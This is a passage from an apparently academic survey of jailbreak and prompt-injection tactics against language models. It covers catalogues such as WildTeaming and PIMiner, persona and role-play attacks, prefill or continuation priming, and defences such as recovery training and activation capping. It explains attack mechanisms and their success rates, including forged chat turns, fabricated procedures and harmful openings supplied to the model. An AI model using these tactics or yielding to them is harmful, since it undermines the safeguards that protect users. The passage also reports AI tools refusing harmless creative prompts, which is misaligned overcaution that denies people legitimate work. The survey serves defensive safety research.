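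That number is a poor estimate of how many distinct ways there are to jailbreak a model. Some groups are too broad. One published example combines direct orders to write harmful text with role assignments and detailed narratives. Other groups are probably too narrow. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone yielded 2,526 groups and WildChat alone yielded 3,903, and the sum is only 741 more than the total for the two collections together. If the researchers drew the groups the same way each time, only about 13% of them occurred in both collections. Many of the groups are probably variants of one another, though there may instead be thousands of rare tactics.

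The source of the prompts also shaped the list. Many users wanted sexual content, and one of the 35 tactics is role-play as a sexual character. People wrote all these prompts, so GPT-4 was identifying human tactics rather than inventing its own.

WildTeaming's automated attacker then combines the mined tactics into new prompts. In the main experiments it received four tactics at a time: three random ones and a "leading sentence" that starts the answer for the target. The researchers always included the leading sentence to stay competitive with PAIR, which used it repeatedly, so its frequency in WildTeaming's attacks doesn't show what the attacker would have chosen.

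### Styles chosen in advance

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranges attacks in a grid, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles along the other. The styles include role play, authority manipulation and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination of harm and style.

At each step, the system takes a prompt from one cell and picks a second cell to aim for. A model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the second cell's category of harm and once to fit its style. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in the second cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in that cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have since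 replaced.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose each prompt's style before the model wrote it, so they didn't need a classifier, which might mislabel prompts. This also stopped the writing model from neglecting whole styles and let them steer the search towards cells that still lacked an effective prompt. But the label then records only what the model was supposed to write. A prompt in the role-play column may contain no role-play, or may succeed for another reason. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) deals with this problem in an attacker for models that read both images and text. A separate model checks whether each attack follows its stated strategy, and attacks that don't are left out of that strategy's success rate.

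A full grid also contains ten prompts for each of the ten styles. It can show that every style works at least sometimes, but not which ones an attacker would use most often if free to choose.

### Libraries that attackers write themselves

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with no list of tactics. One model writes prompts and another scores the target's answers. A third model then receives two past attempts and describes what the higher-scoring prompt did differently. The system stores this description in a library, along with a name, a definition and an example. To limit duplicates, it also shows the third model the existing entries.

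Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that raises the score, so a lucky answer or a scoring error can create one. The entry they highlight combines expert endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. The library also accepts outside strategies, and adding seven from published papers raised the success rate on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%.

PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), builds a similar library for prompt injection. It trained on 20 tasks from each of two benchmarks, against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each attack, a routing model chooses up to three stored strategies that suit the task and target, and the attacker gets ten attempts. Another model later sorts the successes by the mechanism that made them work. It can add a success to an existing strategy, broaden that strategy's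 description, or start a new one.

The finished library contains seven strategies, and two of them account for about 80% of the stored examples. The largest, Fabricated Procedure Gate, has 50 examples, in which the planted text is written to look like an official procedure with the attacker's action as a required step. Forged Chat Turn has 29, in which the planted text copies the formatting that marks a new user message. The other five strategies have between one and eight examples each.

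Some of this concentration comes from PIMiner's design. The sorting model is instructed to use an existing strategy whenever one fits, and the routing model keeps offering existing strategies to the attacker. Strategies found early therefore have an advantage over those found late.

The mix of tactics also depended on the target model. GPT-5-nano accounted for 18 of the 29 forged chat turns, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 23 of the 50 fabricated procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for all eight examples of a strategy that imitates a trusted sender. The most common tactic would probably have been different in a library built against only one of these models.

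There is some evidence that the strategies also work for attackers other than the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues gave the library to PAIR, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target. With the library, PAIR succeeded within ten attempts on 52% of the test tasks, up from 14% without it.

### Four families, and what they leave out

The table sorts representative labels from the four catalogues into families. "Role" means a role assigned to the model, so a user's claim to be a professional counts as a false premise or purpose. A dash means only that none of the labels compared here fits.

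| Family | WildTeaming | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and personas | Assigned personality; good bot and bad bot; evil bot | Role play | — | — |
| Continuation | Leading sentence; fixed output template; continuing past a refusal | — | — | Appended Output Directive |
| False premises and purposes | Invented moral dilemma; false professional pretext | Authority manipulation | Expert testimony with user experience | Fabricated Procedure Gate; Authenticated-Principal Voice Forge |
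| Rewording or re-encoding | Implied harm; coded language; request recast as a script or data file | Misspellings; wordplay | Ciphers (added from published papers) | Authority-Shed Docstring; Entity Data Poisoning |
| None of the four | Distracting instructions; polite tone; orders to ignore earlier instructions | Emotional manipulation | — | Forged Chat Turn; False-History Forge |

About ten of WildTeaming's hand-defined tactics belong in the last row, so it is more than a minor remainder. In PIMiner, the false-premise family holds roughly 90% of the stored examples if it includes forged messages and invented histories, and roughly 60% if those form a separate family.

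The table has no entry for gradual escalation, in which an attacker starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. The systems could not have found it, because WildTeaming mined only single-turn conversations and the other three search for one effective text at a time. X-Teaming's success against the hardened Self-RedTeam models shows that attacks over several turns can be highly effective. Damianakis and Psounis treat escalation as a form of social pressure, in which earlier small commitments become a reason to go on, and leave the number of turns out of their classification.

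Four of the six PIAtlas classes correspond roughly to the four families. Scenario framing covers roles and fiction, output coercion covers dictated openings and formats, social engineering covers false claims and other forms of pressure, and obfuscation covers rewording and encoding. The remaining two are manipulation of the instruction itself, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and structural spoofing, which imitates a trusted format. These two were the most common classes in the benchmark templates, appearing in 99% and 35% of them, although the 99% figure means little because even a plain command counts as manipulating the instruction.

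Roles seem to matter far less in prompt injection than in jailbreaks. *AutoPI* compares several attackers against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning each had only one successful attack that used a role, a fiction or a game, and a third attacker had none. AutoPI, which works through every technique in PIAtlas, succeeded 16 times with such framings, so they could work on that target even though the other attackers hardly used them.

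### How independent the catalogues are

The catalogues share a lot of material, so their agreement on the same families is weaker evidence about the targets than it would be if several teams had discovered those families separately. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rebuilt Rainbow Teaming's grid with twelve styles instead of ten. The 35-item list used to label Self-RedTeam's attacks looks very much like WildTeaming's, since all five of its most common labels have close counterparts there. AutoPI takes its techniques directly from PIAtlas, and the same two researchers created both.

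Even the libraries that start empty draw on earlier work. Wang and colleagues say that PIMiner's strategies derive from publicly documented kinds of attack. The models that write and name these attacks were probably trained on text about jailbreaks, so they may describe a new attack in familiar terms.

Damianakis and Psounis give the best evidence on how far catalogues agree. They collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that 779 described how an attack is built. The rest covered matters such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Every scheme included some categories about construction, but no two divided it in the same way. All 779 fitted into the six PIAtlas classes, but the researchers did the sorting themselves, and classes this broad can fit many different categories. The catalogues agree on general ideas such as pretending, pressuring and disguising,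 but much less on more specific categories.

The number of tactics varies even more. WildTeaming has 35, 5,688 or 105,438 tactics, depending on the stage of processing at which they are counted. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) puts the number in WildTeaming's public release at over 13,000.

### Whether the labels are reliable

Few of these projects tested whether a second person would assign the same labels. WildTeaming reports no such test in its account of the mining. One would have been useful, because its example of "downplaying the request with more nuanced expressions" is a passage telling the model that the setting is fictional and everyone is role-playing, which most readers would call role-play. Samvelyan and colleagues report 83% agreement between people on whether answers were unsafe, but that doesn't measure agreement on the style labels.

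PIAtlas is the main exception. A language model labelled the templates, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing its answers. Their agreement was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are high, but the only human annotator had helped write the definitions, and an outsider might apply them differently.

For AutoPI, three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack. On average, the overlap between two calls' labels was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for the finest level. Because all three calls went to the same model, this overlap shows that the labelling is consistent but not that it is correct. The model provider's safety filter blocked some calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes in the main comparison. If the filter tended to block particular tactics, the counts will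 understate them.

### When one attack has several labels

PIAtlas and WildTeaming allow several labels per attack. The median benchmark template in PIAtlas uses three techniques. Rainbow Teaming assigns one style per prompt, PIMiner files each success under one mechanism, and the Self-RedTeam analysis recorded one main tactic per attack.

Whether a prompt can receive several labels or only one can greatly change how common each tactic appears. Suppose an attacker writes 100 prompts that all dictate the first words of the answer, and that 60 of them also assign a persona while the other 40 claim a research purpose. If several labels are allowed, dictated openings appear in 100% of the prompts. If a judge labels only the most conspicuous tactic in each prompt, the result could be 60% personas, 40% claimed purposes and no dictated openings.

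PIMiner's successful attacks often combine techniques, although its library makes each success look like the work of a single strategy. *AutoPI* built a new PIMiner library for its comparison and labelled the successful attacks under PIAtlas. The three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of them. Those shares add up to 239%, so the average success used at least about 2.4 techniques.

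## Role-play and personas

Most catalogues group villain, professor and storyteller personas under role-play, but each changes a request differently. A villain would give the harmful answer, a professor would give a complete one, and a storyteller needs the answer only for a scene in which nobody really gets hurt. Resistance to villain personas may not extend to the other two, so the label "role-play" is little help in identifying which weakness an attacker has found.

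### Villains who ignore the rules

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of persona jailbreaks. They chose one question for each of 43 kinds of harm. GPT-4 then proposed five personas that would willingly answer each question and wrote three prompts for each persona. Each target model answered every prompt three times. With the personas, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4 itself, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open model Vicuna-33B. GPT-4 also judged the answers and missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher. All three models are long out of date.

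Some of the questions were mild. One asked how a person might spread their views widely, which a model can answer harmlessly, so the low rates of harmful answers without a persona don't show that the models were refusing. When the model plays a propagandist, the same question becomes a request for propaganda. The persona introduced a harmful aim and also made the model more likely to pursue it, so the increase in harmful answers reflects more than a failure to refuse.

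A model may go along with role-play because it learned during pretraining to infer what kind of author is writing and to continue as that author would. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, and tested the idea on truthfulness. Using only the activations of Alpaca, an early chat model, as it read a question, a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be true. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Facts from the training questions could not have helped with the new ones, so the model had probably learned to answer as a truthful kind of author.

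When a prompt asks the model to play a villain, the model writes as that character, and villains in books and films rarely refuse to help with a crime. If safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse as its default assistant character, it may not change how the model plays other characters.

Researchers have found traces of such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that each respond to some kind of text. In web text, one feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. The paper reports that the same feature responded strongly to jailbreaks that assign a persona, and boosting it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

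*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the direction for that character, while failed direct requests barely did. The two groups of prompts differed in both persona and success, so the comparison can't show that the evil character made the jailbreaks succeed.

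A villain is also easy for a developer to spot and train against, as Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play in 2023 suggests.

### Experts and teachers

Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers separately, with different random seeds and forbidden goals, yet the attackers arrived at similar prompts. The prompts often gave the target an authoritative role, such as scientific expert, professor or tutor. Many presented the request as teaching or coursework, and others as academic research or quality control.

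The researchers also followed one successful run from start to finish. The attacker moved from openly adversarial scenes towards academic framing, but asked for detailed technical answers throughout. Early on, the target's refusals were still weakened and almost any framing would have worked, including the adversarial scenes. The attacker probably dropped those scenes because they stopped earning reward as the refusals came back.

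This is suggestive, but Burzyński and colleagues read through prompts without counting them, so we don't know what share used an expert role or whether prompts without one worked equally well. The analysis covered only one target, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning enabled. Every attacker also started as the same model, Qwen3.5 9B, and training penalized drift from it, so their shared tendency to use professor roles could come from Qwen. The judge may also have contributed, since its strict scoring favours roles that call for thorough, technical answers.

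Giving a model an expert role encourages behavior that developers normally want. A good tutor explains every step, and training rewards models for doing the same. Safety training probably misses some of these requests because it teaches models to refuse what sounds malicious, and a request for a lesson doesn't sound malicious. OpenAI's o3 showed this weakness on the two pyrotechnics questions.

*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) compared harmful questions asked directly with the same questions rewritten as tasks for particular professional roles. The direct questions succeeded 9.9% of the time, and the rewritten ones succeeded between 51% and 76% of the time, depending on the role. The rewriting changed the wording of the questions as well as adding a role, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the role.

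A teaching frame can also change what the model produces. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments under seven framings. Under the coaching frame, the models almost never refused, but they labelled the fallacy in between 89.2% and 99.1% of the resulting arguments. A judge that only looked for refusals would have counted nearly every response as a successful jailbreak, although the models had mostly written teaching examples.

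### Stories in which the harm is not real

In the fictional form, the user asks for a scene, a script or a game, and the harmful material appears as something a character says or does. Vague details make a weak scene, which pushes the model towards realism, but accurate instructions work just as well outside the story. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes an automated attacker that rewrites forbidden requests as narrative tasks of this kind.

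The gap in training is harder to close for crime fiction than for villains, because developers can't teach a model to refuse the whole genre. The model has to distinguish depicting a crime from explaining how to commit one, and the fictional frame alone doesn't show which the user wants. Rewarding safe answers, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5, at least focuses training on the details the model writes.

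Honest writers also rely on fictional framing. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports refusals of harmless creative prompts. Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four of them as dangerous cyber content, and an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Some prompts worked on a second try, while for others the researchers had to state that the content was fictitious. The refusals may have come from separate safety filters rather than the models' own training, but in either case, if calling something fiction makes a system more willing to help a novelist, an attacker can make the same claim.

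Fiction and personas may also share some mechanisms inside the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies features that help distinguish a model's assistant answers from its storytelling. Boosting or suppressing these features also moved the model between its assistant voice and a role-play persona. In the GPT-4o study, four of the ten features that most strongly steered the model towards misbehaviour were related to fiction. Neither result shows that an ordinary request for a story weakens refusal.

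### When instructions outweigh refusal

One possible explanation for all three forms is that the model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a role-play prompt contains so many instructions that the model follows them instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues called this kind of conflict "competing objectives."

The best evidence for this comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026). They wrote four role-play templates and divided each into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task, rules and output. They then tried all eight combinations of these parts on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

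Adding the instructions to a scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points on average. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona's effect was smaller partly because it was added last. With the scenario and instructions in place, the models already gave harmful answers at least 53.7% of the time, so the persona could add at most 46.3 points. It produced at least a quarter of the possible increase, which is a modest but not trivial contribution.

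Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the models still detected the harm. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and compared the models' activations on the two. Where role-play had overcome refusal, the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its strength while the model read the request, but only 9% to 14% by the point where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained at that point. The model evidently still detects the harm in a role-play request, but the signal is weak by the time the answer starts.

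To test for causation, the researchers shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards what they would have been without one part of the prompt. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Part of the prompt undone | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
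| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Undoing the scenario or the instructions made every model safer, while undoing the persona made a clear difference only in Gemma. But undoing the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

All four templates used respectable settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. The results therefore provide much evidence about expert roles but very little about villain roles.

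### Refusal as part of the assistant's character

According to the rival explanation, the helpful assistant is one of many characters a model can play, and the tendency to refuse is part of that character, so it weakens when the model plays someone else.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that training can attach a behaviour to a character in this way. Researchers trained models on stories in which helpful and unhelpful characters each had a distinctive reaction, such as talking like a pirate when someone was rude to them. The default assistant mainly picked up the more helpful character's reaction. When a standing instruction made the model sarcastic, it could pick up the reaction of the sarcastic character it resembled. If refusal spreads in the same way, a model trained to refuse as the assistant may still comply when it plays a villain.

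In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. They prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a range from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was at the reviewers' end. They defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles.

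They then tested 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' collection. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. To keep the models closer to the assistant, they used a method called activation capping, which changes the activations *h* at several layers of the model by

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

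Here *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four ability tests, including one of instruction-following. In one conversation, Qwen still played a broker of inside information, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can evidently play a role as instructed without giving the harmful help the role implies, which is hard to explain if obedience alone makes these jailbreaks work.

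A persona's distance from the assistant only roughly predicts how often the model gives harmful answers. In one test, Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the model's position relative to the assistant and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

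Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, offer evidence that helps separate the two explanations. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first, models in character answered more harmful questions than the same models without a persona, but they were worse at following instructions. As the characters faded, the models went back towards refusing harmful questions at their normal rate.

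Greater obedience does not easily explain why personas weaken refusal, because models playing them follow most instructions less well. However, staying in character is itself an instruction, and following it may leave the model with less attention for the others. The personas also made the models refuse harmless questions more often at first, so playing a character seems to make refusal less accurate as well as weaker.

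Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona directly by extracting a direction for a "compliant" persona and adding it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56.2% of the answers were incoherent or leaked only fragments. Removing the direction at the layer where they had added it restored refusal to 96.8%, but this mostly cancels the original change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%.

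The compliant direction was almost unrelated to the assistant axis (their cosine similarity in Llama was 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction), so a model may stop refusing without moving far from the assistant persona. Zhong and Li built the compliant direction from prompts that told the model to be compliant, and some of these prompts asked it to leave out warnings. The direction may therefore reflect obedience as much as character, so the experiment fits either explanation.

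Strengthening refusal may not be enough while the persona remains active. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an experiment on Falcon-Mamba-7B, whose architecture differs from the transformers behind most chatbots. Role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers amplified refusal, 79.5% when they removed the persona direction, and 17.5% when they did both. The persona direction did not oppose refusal this way in the transformers they examined, so the fix may not carry over to those models.

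### Why expert roles are a puzzle

Tutors, researchers, reviewers and consultants are near the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. In the two-turn test, a model near that end very rarely gave harmful answers. Yet Burzyński and colleagues' attackers kept choosing expert roles, which would be a poor choice if jailbreaks worked by moving the model away from that end.

The role itself may have contributed little to the attacks' success. Lu and colleagues assigned a role and then asked the harmful question plainly, while the attackers' prompts added coursework, a research rationale and demands for detail. These additions resemble the scenarios and instructions that mattered most in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment. An expert role may help mainly by making such demands sound normal. Deleting the role from the successful prompts and keeping everything else would test this directly.

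For now, the instruction-following explanation fits expert personas better, and the character explanation fits villain personas better. Fiction could involve both, since a request for a story often includes detailed instructions and a character to voice. In every case, the role the model takes matters as much as whether it leaves its default one. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that giving a model the persona of a safety monitor raised its refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

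Some changes in behaviour accompany drift along the axis without depending on it. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B to hold different beliefs about how far to trust others. All the versions drifted away from the assistant persona, but capping the drift left the trained beliefs almost unchanged.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest current models. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and switched off Qwen's reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 frontier models and finds that some drift substantially from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, but it measures identity and tone, not refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The personas had less effect on refusals of harmless tasks in more capable models. If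 villain and expert personas follow the same trend, experiments on small open models will overstate how well they work on more capable ones.

### Giving the persona to the attacker

Some work assigns a persona to the attacker instead of the target. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) told the model writing the attacks to write as a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge.

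The baseline, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, succeeded on 11% of attempts. Writing as a historical revisionist raised this to 28%, and as a political strategist to 18%. The two ordinary users, a yoga instructor and a stay-at-home mother, reached only 13%. The revisionist's prompts had less varied wording than the baseline's. When a model generated personas to suit each prompt, expert attackers reached 23% with wording about as varied as the baseline's, and ordinary users reached 15% with more varied wording.

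Deng and colleagues used personas to vary the attacker's ideas, since a revisionist may think of different requests than a yoga instructor would. Their results don't show whether GPT-4o refuses less when it plays a character itself.

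## Continuation priming and the first words of an answer

Some of the most successful role-play prompts also told the target how to begin its answer, and this instruction can work without a role. Continuation priming refers to tactics that make compliance the natural way to continue the text. The attacker may ask for a first sentence that agrees to the request, supply a template to fill in, or leave a sentence half-finished. Automated attackers often find these tactics early, along with plain repetition. Continuation priming needs no character or false claim, so it mainly tests whether a model can stop once it has started to comply.

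### Why a model continues what has begun

The text that a model learns to predict in pretraining mostly continues the way it started. A page headed with the name of a dish goes on to list the ingredients, and a letter that opens by turning down an invitation rarely ends by accepting it. A chat model needs this habit of continuing what came before to stay on topic, but the same habit also helps it continue harmful answers.

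Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured how strong continuation priming is. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two Llama models, before any safety training, gave to each token (a word or word fragment). The probability rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, for refusals and harmful answers alike. That is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

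This tendency may explain why safety training changes so little beyond the opening of an answer. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a refusal, training raises the score of each token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. If the first token of the refusal had a probability of 0.02, this factor is 0.98, but it is only 0.01 for a later token that had a probability of 0.99 because the refusal was already under way.

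Lyu and colleagues prove that later tokens contribute almost nothing at the start of training, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, when the model is nearly certain of them. At the probabilities they measured, the push from a single example would still be about half its maximum, so the proof describes an extreme version of what happens in real models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason why later tokens contribute less. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the model that produce them learn from errors throughout the answer, while a late token contributes only its own error.

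Some evidence also suggests that separate parts of a model support refusing and continuing. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that switching off some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, made jailbreaks succeed more often, while switching off others made them succeed less often. The researchers named the two groups safety heads and continuation heads. The test doesn't establish that the second group specifically supports continuation, because damage to any ability that a harmful answer needs would also lower the success rate.

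### Measuring how deep safety training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, defined shallow alignment as training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. To measure this, they compared a safety-trained model with its base model, the version that had only been through pretraining. At each position *k* in a harmful answer, they calculated

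*D*<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>aligned</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>base</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) )

Here *x* is the harmful request, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and each π is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the safety-trained model's probability for a token and *q* is the base model's. It is zero when both models assign the same probability to every token.

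Suppose the base model starts with a refusing word 5% of the time and the safety-trained model does so 98% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.8. Now suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model switches to refusing 8% of the time and the safety-trained model does so 10% of the time. The divergence at that point is about 0.003.

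Qi and colleagues tested 330 harmful requests, paired with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The comparison measures more than the effect of safety training, since the chat models had also learned to follow instructions. Some of the decline would probably occur with any two models, because the next token becomes easier for both to predict as the fixed text gets longer.

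Tests with fixed openings give more direct evidence. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Base models have no safety training, but starting their answers with a short refusal made them look fairly safe. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2's base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma's.

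When researchers began the Llama 2 chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one and let it continue, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't start to help with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

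The weakness persists in models newer than Llama 2 and Gemma 7B. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that supplying the first words of an answer still worked on every recent open-weight model tested. Larger models were generally no safer, though some reasoning models resisted better than others.

Most of the automated attackers in this report write only the prompt, so they have to get the target to generate a compliant opening. Tests that supply this opening show what is likely to happen once the target does so.

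### A worked example

Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 98% of harmful requests. When it opens any other way, it still refuses partway through 10% of the time. It therefore gives harmful answers in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of cases, which would look good in an ordinary safety test. If someone supplies a compliant opening, the model can no longer open with a refusal, and the rate rises to 90%.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to turn back 95% of the time. The rate in ordinary use falls to 0.1%, and the rate with a supplied opening falls to 5%. If the developer had instead raised the share of opening refusals from 98% to 99.9%, the rate in ordinary use would also have fallen to about 0.1%, so an ordinary test would give about the same result for both models. But the rate with a supplied opening would have stayed at 90%.

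A prompt that makes the model less likely to open with a refusal falls between the two cases. If a tactic lowers the rate of opening refusals from 98% to 40%, the original model gives harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 3% for the one trained to turn back. Over 25 independent plain requests, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer would be about 36% with the original model and about 2.5% with the one trained to turn back.

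### Training models to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried this remedy on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They wrote what they called safety recovery examples for 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Otherwise, it was an ordinary refusal. Answers that switch partway are incoherent, which is why they rarely appear in normal training data. The researchers also trained the model on its own answers to harmless instructions to keep it useful.

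| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG strings, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG strings, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement extended to attacks that don't supply the first words of the answer. GCG's strings make an agreeable opening more likely, and varied sampling gives the model more chances to open with something other than a refusal. The retrained model's answers beat an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining, so the model lost little usefulness.

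But the protection weakens deeper into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested supplied openings up to thousands of tokens long. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to continue. A version trained with recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests.

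Harmless training can also undo the remedy. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the retrained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found the original Llama 2 similarly fragile. Six training steps on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the first few tokens most. When they penalized changes to the first five tokens, the rate after a full run of the same attack was only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

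Recovery training has had mixed results against prompts written by automated attackers. In the worked example, a model that turns back 95% of the time resists any tactic that only changes its opening. But on Gemma 2 9B, AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained version and 92% against the ordinary one. This may be because recovery examples pair plainly worded requests with harmful openings, so the model is never trained to turn back when the request itself is disguised. The same training made Llama 2 more robust to such attacks, but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

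Lyu and colleagues argue that training models to refuse for longer addresses only part of the problem. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The model could switch to a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusing, because the most recent words redirected what it wrote next. They therefore trained models to recover from whichever inserted passage did the most damage, which improved resistance to this attack. An ordinary user can't edit the middle of an answer, so the experiment is better evidence about how refusal works than about the risk in a chat window.

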